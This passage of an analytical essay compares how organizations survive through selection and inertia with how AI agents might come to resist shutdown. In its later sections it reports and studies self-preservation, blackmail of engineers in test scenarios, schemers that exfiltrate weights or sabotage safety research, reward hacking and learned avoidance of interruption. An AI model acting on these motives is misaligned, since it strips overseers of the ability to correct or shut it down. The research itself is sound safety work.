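Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) make a similar assumption of ignorance but reach the opposite conclusion. They consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, and treat every goal that would have produced the right behavior in training as equally likely. For each goal that favors shutdown, they can construct others that favor a state the agent can keep returning to while it is running. If there are many such states, and the agent cares enough about the distant future, most possible goals favor staying on.

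Thorstad rejects the assumption because people and AI models both apply what they have learned to new cases. Someone who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake, even if they have never come across one before. This seems right, and it is also a reason not to draw general conclusions from Gallow's result about random desires. Gallow notes that a system trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. His result is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone leads to self-preservation, but we can infer little from it about a coding agent halfway through a known task.

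### Goals that hold only while the system is running

The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a different objection in an essay for Human Progress. He thinks the argument's idea of a goal comes from living things. Natural selection gave animals lasting aims that almost all depend on staying alive, whereas a chess program's "goal" covers one game or even one move. No chess program resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate. Boudry recommends that designers give every AI system goals that apply only while it is running and that remain subject to further instructions. They might also add a rule that sets a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

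The chess program is weak evidence because, like MuZero, it doesn't meet the premises about knowledge and ability. Boudry also describes language models as responding only when someone queries them, which doesn't fit an agent that works through a long list of bugs.

His recommendation is better, but it depends on the wording. The goal "Fix as many bugs as you can while you are running" applies only while the agent runs, but the agent will still fix more bugs if it runs longer. To remove the incentive to keep running, the goal has to leave the length of the run out of the comparison, as Thornley's proposal does. The rule against resistance raises *c*, so Thornley's doubts about whether training would produce a general aversion or a list of specific ones apply to it. Omohundro is even more pessimistic, expecting a capable system to treat any barrier to its goal as another problem to solve.

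Defenders of the argument add that developers will not settle for agents with short-lived goals, because people want AI systems to carry out long projects. These projects require instrumental subgoals, such as getting access to data, protecting work in progress and finding ways around obstacles. On this view, training AI systems to succeed at long tasks also trains them in the kind of reasoning that identifies shutdown as an obstacle. According to Chin, this makes agents hard to design, because one that gives up at the first setback is useless, but one that never gives up may treat a human correction as another setback.

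Simple arithmetic supports the defenders. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that someone shuts the agent down. Suppose also that nobody else will finish its work and that it could disable the off-switch at the start. Disabling the switch raises the chance of success from 99% to 100% for a one-day task, and from 0.99^100, or about 37%, to 100% for a hundred-day task. With *c* at 0.2, the agent leaves the switch alone for the short task and disables it for the long one. However, this result depends on nobody else finishing the work. If the agent saves its progress and another instance can resume the next morning, a shutdown sets even a long project back very little.

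Some defenders also argue that the system does not need a lasting goal of its own, because it could recognize during each new task that shutdown would prevent it from finishing. Critics reply that a system that takes its goal from its instructions could also take its limits from them, including an instruction to put allowing shutdown ahead of everything else. Such a system would be much easier to deal with than a schemer, a model that pursues a hidden goal of its own and so has a reason to evade those limits. Experiments are needed to determine how well written limits of this kind work in practice.

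### The comparison with leaders of organizations

The inequality also applies to a director deciding whether to fight her agency's closure. For most of the British boards, *c* was high because they deferred to an elected government, and the museums council raised *p* by finding other organizations to take over its work.

But a director usually outlives her agency and can take her cause to another job, which raises *p* again. Once a coding agent's only running instance stops, the agent can do no more work on the bug list. The work continues only if someone starts another instance or assigns the bugs to someone else.

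A single AI system can also have the goal, the plan and the means. A coding agent working to finish the list may also read the shutdown notice and have permission to edit the shutdown script, so it needs no one's agreement to act. In an organization, these are usually divided among different people. A policy officer may care most about the mission while the chief executive hears of the threat first, and the allies who could stop it may be in the House of Lords and have their own purposes. Any of them can refuse to help, and a climber with a better offer may leave. Omohundro remarks that when an agent has many components, conflict between individually rational parts often makes the whole behave irrationally.

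This division can save an organization as well as end it, because outsiders may defend the organization, as they defended the office of Chief Coroner when it was vacant. An AI system might survive in the same way if its users objected to its removal, even if it never reasoned about shutdown.

Developers can also divide an AI system, with one agent doing the work and another controlling the permissions. The agents would then have to cooperate to resist shutdown, as people in an agency do. But if both are instances of the same model with the same goal, they may agree more easily than a director and her deputy would.

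## Selection among organizations

A population of organizations can come to look built for survival even if nobody in it tried to survive. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travelers who set out from Chicago, each picking a road at random. Only one road has gas stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road, and an observer might admire their foresight. If someone then moved the gas to a different road, the travelers stranded there could start up again, and the observer would see the traffic shift even though no traveler had changed route.

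The American economist Armen Alchian objected to the common assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that nobody can pick out the most profitable action when every action might turn out well or badly. But firms that lose money disappear, whatever their owners intended, so the firms that survive are the profitable ones. A surviving firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a race in which everyone loafs.

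Selection limits what interviews can reveal. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he has kept his workforce as it was. Firms that happen to use less labor relative to their capital now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labor. The businessmen are telling the truth, but the industry has changed as if they had responded to the higher wages. Similarly, the interviews with British officials about the 2010 cuts can't show why the surviving bodies as a group have the features they do.

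### Luck and long life

A firm that has lasted a hundred years may owe its survival to luck rather than skill. Alchian illustrates this with an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. Half the pairs finish on the second toss. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs will still be playing after a thousand years.

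If the game runs a hundred times as long, only about a tenth as many pairs are still playing, so the remaining pairs become less and less likely to stop in any given year. A pair that has played for ten years has roughly a 5% chance of finishing in the next year, and a pair that has played for a century has about a 0.5% chance. The chance falls even though nobody has learned anything and the coins are still fair, because in the pairs that last, one player has built up a large lead that takes a long time to lose. An organization's savings, property or goodwill can work like that lead, so a lucky first decade might protect a mediocre organization for several more decades.

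Alchian concludes that we can't infer anything about luck from an old firm's age until we know how many firms started out, and how large, risky and frequent their gambles were. In 1976, Herbert Kaufman emphasized how hard leaders work to keep their agencies going, but in *Time, Chance, and Organizations* (1985) he attributed survival more to luck, arguing that the organizations that survive are not, as a group, better run than the ones that die. Kaufman's two positions are compatible, because if leaders everywhere work about equally hard, their effort may keep all their organizations going longer, but it can't explain why some outlast others.

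### Structural inertia

The travelers in Alchian's example never change roads. Hannan and Freeman thought that real organizations are nearly as resistant to change, and they doubted that leaders could redirect them. Their 1977 paper, *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, offered competition and selection as an alternative to the dominant view that organizations adapt to their surroundings. According to a profile by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002), Hannan wondered why failure was so common if organizations could change so easily.

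Hannan and Freeman developed the idea of structural inertia in 1984. An organization is inert in their sense if it reorganizes much more slowly than its surroundings change, so even one that reorganizes regularly can be inert in a fast-moving industry. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) sets out why such organizations might last longer. Customers, investors and members want an organization to be reliable and able to account for what it does. In 1961, for example, Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed every shuttle passenger a seat, provided an extra aircraft for one person because the scheduled flight was full, and the publicity more than made up for the cost.

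To be reliable, an organization has to do the same things in the same way day after day, which requires formal goals and standard routines. But these also make it hard to change, partly because members defend arrangements that suit them. Trying to change the organization's core (its stated goals, lines of authority, main technology or basic marketing strategy) makes it less reliable for a while and so more likely to fail. Organizations that seldom try such changes should therefore last longer. Their rigidity is a by-product of being reliable, though it may look like stubbornness.

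Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, prove from a formal version of the theory that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population (one that no new organizations enter). The population can become more rigid even if no individual organization does.

If established organizations change slowly and at some risk, most large changes in a population must come from closures and foundings. Hannan and Freeman therefore expected the features of today's organizations to reflect the conditions at their founding more than what they have learned since. The March of Dimes only partly fits this theory. When it changed its stated goal, a core feature, it lost supporters as the theory would predict, but it recovered.

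Larger studies also have mixed results. Kelly and Amburgey followed American airlines from 1962 to 1985, a period that includes the industry's deregulation in 1978, and found that changes in an airline's basic strategy were unrelated to its chances of survival. They also review two earlier studies, of voluntary organizations in Toronto and savings and loan associations in California, which together examined twelve kinds of core change. Five made failure more likely and seven had no clear effect. In Toronto, older voluntary organizations and day care centers were more likely than younger ones to change their core features, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

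These results are evidence against the claim that major change is generally dangerous, but they aren't conclusive. Kelly and Amburgey count a takeover as a failure, so a healthy airline bought by a rival would count as one. Organizations also choose when to change. Some may do so because they are about to fail and others because they have the money, and either would distort the comparison.

### The example of a thousand agencies

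Suppose a government has 1,000 agencies. Half are sturdy, with a 2% chance of being terminated each year, and half are fragile, with a 10% chance. No agency changes, and the government creates no new ones. After 20 years, about 334 sturdy agencies (500 × 0.98^20) and 61 fragile ones (500 × 0.90^20) are expected to remain.

| Years | Sturdy agencies left | Fragile agencies left | Sturdy share | Average hazard |
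|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 409 | 174 | 70% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 334 | 61 | 85% | 3.2% |
| 40 | 223 | 7 | 97% | 2.3% |

The average hazard falls by nearly half in 20 years because the fragile agencies close and drop out of the average, although each agency's yearly chance of closing stays the same.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 agencies are identical and that they learn. Each starts with a hazard of 6%, which falls with experience to 4.4% after ten years and 3.2% after twenty. A historian who knew only how many agencies had closed at each age could not distinguish this government from the first one. A hazard that falls with age is therefore weak evidence that organizations learn to survive. If the historian could identify the sturdy agencies, perhaps by their legal basis, the difference would be obvious, because the hazard within each group would be flat in the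 first government.

Young organizations tend to fail more often than old ones. In 1965, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe explained this "liability of newness" partly by learning. People in a new organization have to learn their roles and how to work together while winning customers from established rivals. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, conclude that most of the evidence supports the pattern, but they also note that it could arise because the population mixes organizations with different risks of failure.

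They also report that Hannan allowed statistically for hidden differences between organizations and still found that the hazard fell with age. This is some evidence that individual organizations become safer as they age. It isn't conclusive, because researchers can't observe these differences and have to assume how they are distributed, and a different assumption might reduce the estimated effect of age. Even if organizations do become safer, they may not have learned anything. Singh and Lumsden suggest that age may stand in for support from outside institutions, which would be closer to entrenchment than to learning. Older organizations may also just have a comfortable lead, like Borel's players.

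### Sorting and evolution

In the example, agencies close but none begin. Toman and Flegr (2017), in *Stability-based sorting*, distinguish this kind of sorting, in which the more stable things remain, from natural selection, which requires new things to arise from earlier ones by reproduction or copying. Both are forms of selection, but sorting can only act on what already exists, so the average hazard of the agencies can't fall below 2%, however much time passes.

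Suppose now that every agency that closes is replaced. If half the replacements are always sturdy, the population settles at five sturdy agencies for each fragile one, because the fragile ones close five times as fast, and the average hazard stays at about 3.3%. If each new agency instead copies a randomly chosen survivor, the sturdy share keeps rising toward 100%. Copies may also differ slightly from their originals. If one has a hazard of 1%, its own copies will tend to take over, and later copies can improve on those. The population then evolves because it has variation, unequal survival and inheritance, the conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970.

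Researchers disagree about whether real organizations inherit anything. Reydon and Scholz (2014) argue in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology* that they don't in the way evolution requires. They say successful organizations do not breed at all, let alone "breed true" as successful animals do by having offspring that closely resemble them. They also object to how organizational ecology, the field that Hannan and Freeman founded, defines a population. It groups organizations by a shared form, such as all the breweries in a country. A brewery that turned into something entirely new would no longer belong to the group, so the group could never evolve a new form. Biologists instead define a population by descent and mating, so later generations can differ greatly from their ancestors and still belong to it.

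Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, had already accepted the objection about definitions but concluded that the theory was incomplete rather than incompatible with Darwin's. On this view, organizations pass on their routines, or established ways of doing things. Reydon and Scholz are willing to treat routines as things organizations copy, but see no reason to think the copies go mainly to organizations of the same kind.

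Dollimore (2014), in a reply also titled *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, gives examples of how companies pass on their routines. Employees take a company's routines with them when they leave to start another in the same industry. In the hard disk drive industry, the know-how these spin-offs inherited affected their survival. Owners of franchised restaurants closely follow the parent company's formula. A merger combines the routines of two firms, which Dollimore compares to mating.

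These examples show that some organizations reproduce, but not that inheritance makes organizations more durable over the generations. That would require organizations that last to leave more copies than those that don't. Franchises plausibly meet this condition, because a chain that does well opens more restaurants. Spin-offs may not, since employees can also leave a failing company to found new ones, and they may take its bad habits along. Government agencies are even less likely to meet it, because they seldom found other agencies, although legislators can copy the charter of an agency that has lasted.

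Alchian treats imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. Firms that can't calculate the best course copy what successful firms seem to have in common, such as their usual markups and accounting ratios. Some copy badly and find something better by accident. But imitators can't always tell which features made a firm successful. If it was just lucky, like the last of Borel's players, copying all its methods wouldn't make them more likely to survive.

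### When selection is weak

Selection can sort agencies only if some of them close. Suppose the sturdy and fragile agencies had annual chances of closing of 0.2% and 1% instead of 2% and 10%. The fragile ones would still be five times as likely to close, but after 20 years about 480 sturdy and 409 fragile agencies would remain, and the sturdy share would have risen only from 50% to 54%. Researchers disagree about how often government agencies close, so selection among them could be strong or negligible.

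A lack of competitors also weakens selection. Alchian's firms survive by doing better than their rivals, but a country usually has only one national weather service. If it forecasts badly, there may be no better service to take over its budget, and the government is more likely to replace the director than to close the service.

Even where closures are common, survival may have little to do with performance. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, review several reasons. Political and social competition can matter as much as technical merit, and spare resources can keep a weak organization going through bad years. An inferior type of organization can even dominate because it came first and people grew used to it. Selection may then be strong but favor something other than doing the job well. If outside support generally protects public bodies, as it seems to have done in Britain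 after 2010, the survivors will tend to be well connected, whether or not they perform well. The mix of organizations will change by luck alone only if closures are unrelated to every lasting feature of an organization.

In Levinthal and Posen's computer simulation, organizations look for better ways of working by trial and error, and selection removes those performing poorly at a particular moment, including some that would later have done very well. Such mistakes are rarer among organizations with steady performance, because their present results better predict their future ones. A steadier type of organization can therefore make up most of the survivors even if its long-run performance is worse on average. For example, an agency that spends its first three years on an ambitious project may have nothing to show at its first budget review, while an agency with modest results every month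 gets through. The simulation gives some support to Hannan and Freeman's idea that reliable organizations last, without their assumption that customers and investors prefer reliability for its own sake.

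## Selection and imitation in the training of an AI model

Like a budget review, reinforcement learning keeps whatever is performing well at the time, but it keeps computations inside one model. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described this process in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They expect a model to end up with computations that make it behave in ways that lead training to strengthen them.

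### How training strengthens a computation

Suppose the coding agent is still in training and a program it wrote fails a test. One of the agent's computations makes it likely to reread the error message. The agent rereads it, finds the bug and passes the test, so its reward rises and training gives that computation more influence. If rereading had not helped, the computation would probably have lost influence.

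Researchers could estimate a computation's influence by disabling it and seeing how much the model's actions change. Mallen and Shlegeris call a computation a motivation if it favors actions that it predicts will lead to a particular result. The term is only a tool for predicting behavior, so a model can have motivations in this sense without feeling anything.

To predict which motivations will gain influence, they draw a causal diagram. The agent's actions affect its test results and the grading model's score, which in turn affect the reward. The reward determines how much influence the computations behind those actions have after release. For each motivation, they then ask whether acting on it would also raise the reward.

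Whether training strengthens a motivation can depend on what the agent is able to do. For example, an agent might want a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can edit the file, doing so raises the number but not the reward used in training, so training doesn't strengthen the motivation. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the number and the reward, so training strengthens the motivation.

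The motivations that developers intend a model to have are often not the ones that get the most reward in training. For example, some coding tests contain mistakes, and an agent that aims only to write correct code will score lower than one that also satisfies the faulty tests.

### Fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures of habits

Three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum reward in this diagram. They can produce the same behavior in training but different behavior when the agent learns that a newer model will replace it.

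A *fitness-seeker* is a model whose final goal is either influence after training or something that closely causes it, such as reward. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the classic example aims for a high reward on the current episode. Such a model has little reason to oppose being replaced between episodes, though it might resist a shutdown that cut the current episode short. A fitness-seeker whose goal is to stay deployed has more reason to oppose replacement. But it may try to prevent it by being as helpful and well behaved as possible, because developers are unlikely to keep a model they catch sabotaging its replacement.

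Developers could try to tell a reward-seeker from a model that wants to stay deployed by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train the tendency away, while the model that wants to stay deployed would refuse.

A *schemer* wants influence after training because it serves some further goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It would resist replacement by a model that would not pursue that goal, and might welcome a successor that would pursue it better. It may also risk its deployment by copying its weights to an outside computer, making a deal with the developers or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. The further goal can vary by context. Mallen and Shlegeris report that Claude 3 Opus rarely schemed, but that when it did, it was protecting animal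 welfare in some contexts and its own harmlessness in others.

A *mixture of narrow habits*, also called a kludge, has no single aim. One habit may lead the agent to satisfy the tests, another to flatter the grading model and another to close every bracket it opens. The agent's response to the news about Friday depends on which habits the message triggers. A habit of working until every test passes might make it ignore the engineers, while a habit of following their latest instruction would make it stop. Neither habit requires the agent to have any view about its own future.

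A schemer's reasoning about survival explains its behavior, but that reasoning is itself a product of selection. Training strengthened it because it led to highly rewarded behavior.

All three kinds can earn the same reward, so which one training produces depends on other factors. A single general motivation may take fewer parameters than a separate habit for every situation, and it also works on unfamiliar tasks. However, habits are quicker to apply, and a reward-seeker saves the time that a schemer spends working out why reward is useful. Mallen and Shlegeris also mention that far more possible goals lead to scheming than to fitness-seeking. One reader objected that such counts mean little without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. This seems right, because the more numerous goals aren't necessarily more likely to emerge if training favors some goals over others.

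In a LessWrong essay, Anders thinks training will most likely produce models that seek reward on the current episode, because reinforcement learning favors them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) finds that current models' misbehavior is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Redwood considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers in many ways.

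### When training favors avoiding interruption

Reinforcement learning can make an agent avoid interruption even if nothing it computes represents its own survival. Suppose a share *f* of training episodes contain an interruption the agent could avoid, perhaps by ignoring a message. In these episodes, carrying on earns an average reward of 0.9 and stopping earns 0. If the agent currently carries on with probability *p*, these episodes contribute *f* × 0.9 × *p* to its expected reward.

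Training changes *p* by adjusting its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value while *p* stays between 0 and 1. A small increase in the log-odds raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. The push on the habit, meaning the gradient of expected reward with respect to the log-odds, is therefore

*f* × 0.9 × *p*(1 − *p*).

With *f* at 0.05 and *p* at 0.1, the push is about 0.004. If no episode contains an avoidable interruption, *f* and the push are both zero. If stopping earns a reward of 1, the 0.9 becomes 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and training weakens the habit.

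The push is also very small when the agent rarely carries on initially. In the table, *f* stays at 0.05, and each update is assumed to raise the log-odds by exactly the size of the push.

| Starting probability of carrying on | Initial push | Updates needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.004 | about 300 |
| 1% | 0.0004 | about 2,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.00004 | about 22,500 |

In practice, training estimates each update to the model from a limited number of attempts. If the agent never happens to keep going in those attempts, it is never rewarded for doing so and may not develop the habit.

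This calculation does not depend on what the agent knows. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a paper on making robots safe to interrupt, describes how an agent might happen to lock a door that keeps its operator away from the off-button. The episode then lasts longer and brings more reward, so the agent learns to lock the door without knowing that the button exists. The paper suggests that a reward for being interrupted could make up for the loss. In the example, a reward of exactly 0.9 for stopping would reduce the push to zero, but a larger one could teach the agent to cause interruptions.

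*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect in a tiny simulated warehouse. The agent loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Its direct route crosses a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. It can instead take a detour over a button that disables the interruption. Two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, were trained on this task, each using a network with just two hidden layers of 100 nodes. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not.

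The difference comes from how each algorithm learns from an interruption. A2C learns from the rewards that actually follow its moves, including the points lost while stuck in the cell. Rainbow estimates how good each move would be if the best available moves came after it. When an interruption overrides the agent's move, Rainbow records the result under the forced move, so its estimate for the move toward the goal stays high and the detour offers no advantage. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, had already proved that a simpler algorithm of Rainbow's type does not learn to prevent interruptions, and that a small change can give other algorithms the same property. The formula for the push assumes an algorithm more like A2C, as do Mallen and Shlegeris.

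In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of these grids without explaining the rules. One version of Qwen3 scored very well on accepting interruption, but only because it mistook the interruption cell for an object to collect. It moved straight into the cell, and when it stopped moving, it concluded that it had picked the object up. A model's failure to resist shutdown is therefore weak evidence that training has made it willing to stop.

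Ordinary coding exercises may contain no shutdown notices, which would make *f* zero. But they contain plenty of crashed programs, locked files and missing permissions, and an agent receives more reward if it gets past them. Chin reports that researchers at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding may be partly responsible for self-preserving behavior. This could happen if the same computation in a model responds to both locked files and shutdown notices as obstacles. Then *f* would have to include every episode with such an obstacle, and it could be large. Experiments could test whether models do treat the two alike.

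### Instrumental goals that become final

An agent that repeatedly works out that it must keep running to finish its task could save time by skipping that reasoning and favoring whatever keeps it running. Survival would then become a final goal, much as the party did for Michels's officials, and the agent would resist being switched off even after finishing the bug list.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers how training might turn widely useful instrumental goals, such as gaining knowledge or resources, into final ones. He cites an experiment in which a small neural network learned to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network often went to the top right corner anyway and ignored the cheese on the way. Going to the corner had earned as much reward in training as looking for cheese,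 and was evidently easier to learn.

Survival could become a goal in the same way only if it varied during training and the agent's actions affected it. Gaining knowledge helps in almost every episode, but an agent that nobody ever tries to shut down gets no extra reward for avoiding shutdown. Kokotajlo's more general doubt is that instrumental goals of this kind are only a small part of the goals that would correlate with reward. For both reasons, training seems more likely to produce curiosity than a direct aversion to shutdown.

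The same process could turn a schemer into a fitness-seeker. A schemer pursues reward to achieve some later goal, but in training it may never have to do anything except get reward. The computations for deciding when to stop pursuing reward go unused and may disappear, leaving reward as the final goal. Survival would then matter to the model only as far as it affected reward.

### Developers' choice of which model to release

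Companies test a model before releasing it, and these tests select for different traits than training does. A reward-seeker may do extremely well in training but reveal its motive when developers offer it a reward for harmful behavior. Schemers and models that want to stay deployed have a reason to behave well in the tests, and will tend to pass if they are skillful enough.

Suppose a company has 100 candidate models, of which 50 have the intended motivations, 40 are reward-seekers and 10 are schemers. (These numbers are made up.) Its tests reject 10% of the first group, 80% of the reward-seekers and 20% of the schemers. That leaves 45 models with the intended motivations, 8 reward-seekers and 8 schemers. The share with the intended motivations has risen from 50% to 74%, but schemers now make up half of the models with unintended motivations, compared with a fifth before the tests.

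Schemers won't always be skillful enough to avoid detection. One that can't tell a test from a real opportunity may reveal itself by acting too soon. Developers may also be able to examine a model's computations directly.

Choosing among finished models in this way closely resembles Sober's classroom, but training changes the model itself, so Sober's contrast applies only in part. Kokotajlo similarly compares a company's trials of different models and training methods to evolution by natural selection, and training itself to what an animal learns during its life.

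Selection and imitation are not fully separate, because companies also use test results to change their training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown in fictional scenarios. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on situations similar to the tests, and the blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Repeated testing can therefore produce models that fit the tests better than they fit the developers' intentions.

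### Survival talk learned from human writing

A model may also produce pleas for its survival because it has learned to continue human writing in which people and fictional machines plead for theirs. This can happen even if training never rewarded survival and the model has no goal that survival would serve. Natural selection is still part of the explanation, because people descend from ancestors who avoided death long enough to have children, and human writing is full of the resulting fears and arguments. The model imitates that writing without having gone through natural selection itself.

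*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) gives this explanation for the behavior of language models in a simulated world where agents need energy to live. No model had instructions to survive, but all acted as if they were trying to. Some put themselves first, some gave up resources for the group, and others concentrated on reproducing. The explanation is plausible, but the models could also have inferred from the energy rules that they were playing a survival game.

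In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) told twelve models that they would shut down, and ran ten trials of each version of the message. Adding a fictional history of the model's reasoning increased survival talk in ten of the twelve. A reminder that the model had no self, goals or continuity reduced it in most of them. Both results are consistent with the models continuing a story. But the reminder could also have worked as an instruction about how to answer, and the automatic scoring covered only what the models wrote, not what they would do with access to the off-switch.

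Better evidence comes from changing a model's training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI. They then tested the versions on two sets of dilemmas, thousands in all, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. For two of the versions, about 1% of the training text was artificial documents about AI systems in dilemmas like those in the main set. None of these documents matched the second set.

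| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, main set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the 45% rate doesn't indicate a tendency to misbehave. The differences between the versions are the relevant evidence. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate, and adding stories of good behavior lowered it much further, even on dilemmas the documents had not covered. Stories of bad behavior had a small effect that didn't carry over to the second set of dilemmas.

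Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same further training and tested them on dilemmas about deception and flattery as well as survival. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. But the version trained on text about misbehaving AI now also did better than the ordinary one, which simple imitation would not predict. The further training used example answers and comparisons between answers rather than long tasks with rewards, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect would survive heavy reinforcement learning.

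Anthropic's investigation of the blackmail concerned much larger models. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, whether the behavior had spread from training on other skills, or whether safety training had left a gap in which expectations from pretraining still shaped the model's behavior. They attributed the blackmail mainly to the gap. At the time, most safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while the blackmail occurred when the model was acting as an agent with tools.

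Several results suggest that the blackmail came from imitation. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the model's behavior improved during that stage even without the earlier training, which counts against the idea that rewards were producing the blackmail.

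In a public statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic names internet text about evil, self-preserving AI as the original source of the blackmail. But stories about admirable AI might suppress blackmail whatever had produced it, so their effect doesn't establish that cause. The effect of the character's name is good evidence that expectations about AI characters matter, but it doesn't identify which texts those expectations came from.

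Models can also learn self-preservation from example answers and apply it more widely. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* describes the experiment that produced the help-desk model's pitch to stay switched on. Each training example was a single reply. One answered "Are you alive?" by denying biological life and then explaining why the model's continued operation mattered. The trained models argued for their survival in conversations of up to eight turns, across 36 new scenarios. The experiment shows that imitation can produce this behavior, but not that it does so in models that nobody trained for the purpose.

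Imitation and selection can also work together. In the interruption example, a model that starts with a 10% chance of carrying on reaches 50% about 75 times sooner than one that starts at 0.1%, and training on human writing could produce the higher starting chance. A model might also learn from that writing to continue the reasoning of a character who works out that shutdown would ruin her plans. If the model then applies that reasoning to its own task and acts on the conclusion, its behavior is both imitation and reasoned self-preservation. Mallen and Shlegeris expect imitation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

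### The order of training and the effect of reflection

The behavioral selection model assumes that each motivation faces the same test throughout training, but what an AI learns early can determine what it tries later. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI that is caught and penalized a few times for a particular way of cheating. It stops trying, so it never discovers a subtler version that would have earned more reward. They accept that their approach won't be much use for predicting motivations if training often works like this.

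Çağatan and Zhao found something similar when they trained smaller language models on several of the grid tasks. The models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned a reasonably high reward, and they settled on it before discovering safer ones. Neither using larger models nor prompting them to explore solved the problem. Çağatan and Zhao didn't train models on the off-switch task, so this is evidence about the order of learning in general, not about interruption. It suggests that a model might keep stopping on request if it learned to do so before it encountered any reward for carrying on.

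Another criticism is that the theory rules out very little without further assumptions about which motivations are easy to learn. Its definition of motivation is so broad that any behavior counts as the pursuit of something, even if only of the action the model took. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this breadth an advantage because it lets them describe goals and habits in the same terms.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, praised the essay but pointed out that it omits reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AI systems. A model that can examine its own goals might decide that some of them conflict or that it has no good reason to hold them. A coding agent trained into a habit of avoiding interruption might notice the habit and reject it as a quirk of training. Or it might conclude that its survival matters and start to plan for it.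 In either case, the rewards that produced the habit would no longer be enough to predict the agent's behavior.

In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that the omission was important and that reflection might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Mallen still considers the theory useful in the short to medium term, but compares AI models with people, whose motivations are strongly influenced by culture as well as natural selection. Models that can remember, communicate with other instances and influence their own learning may likewise keep acquiring motivations after release.

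## Selection among AI systems in use

After release, the coding agent is one of many AI systems in use. Customers compare it with its rivals, its developer decides whether to keep running it, and other companies imitate whatever seems to work. Some systems stay in use and become the starting point for later ones, while others disappear. Unlike behavioral selection, which shapes computations inside one model, this process selects among whole models and products. It can make a trait common even if training first produced that trait by accident.

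### Competition between developers

Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection are variation, unequal survival or reproduction, and inheritance. None of them requires genes or living things, so a population of software could meet them.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects economic and military competition to produce a population of AI agents subject to natural selection. The agents will differ because a corporation, an army and a private user want different things from them. New agents will resemble older ones because developers modify existing versions, imitate successful rivals and reuse training data and designs. Some agents will spread further than others. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft built its replacement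 on the technology behind Google Chrome. Much of Chrome's design therefore survives in a competitor's product, even though browsers don't reproduce biologically.

Hendrycks then imagines two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one so integrated into daily operations that switching it off is inconvenient. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to last and to shape later systems, whether or not it planned to make itself indispensable. Rules against bad behavior can also put a system at a disadvantage. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, and may earn its owner less. Hendrycks calls traits "selfish" if they help a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends.

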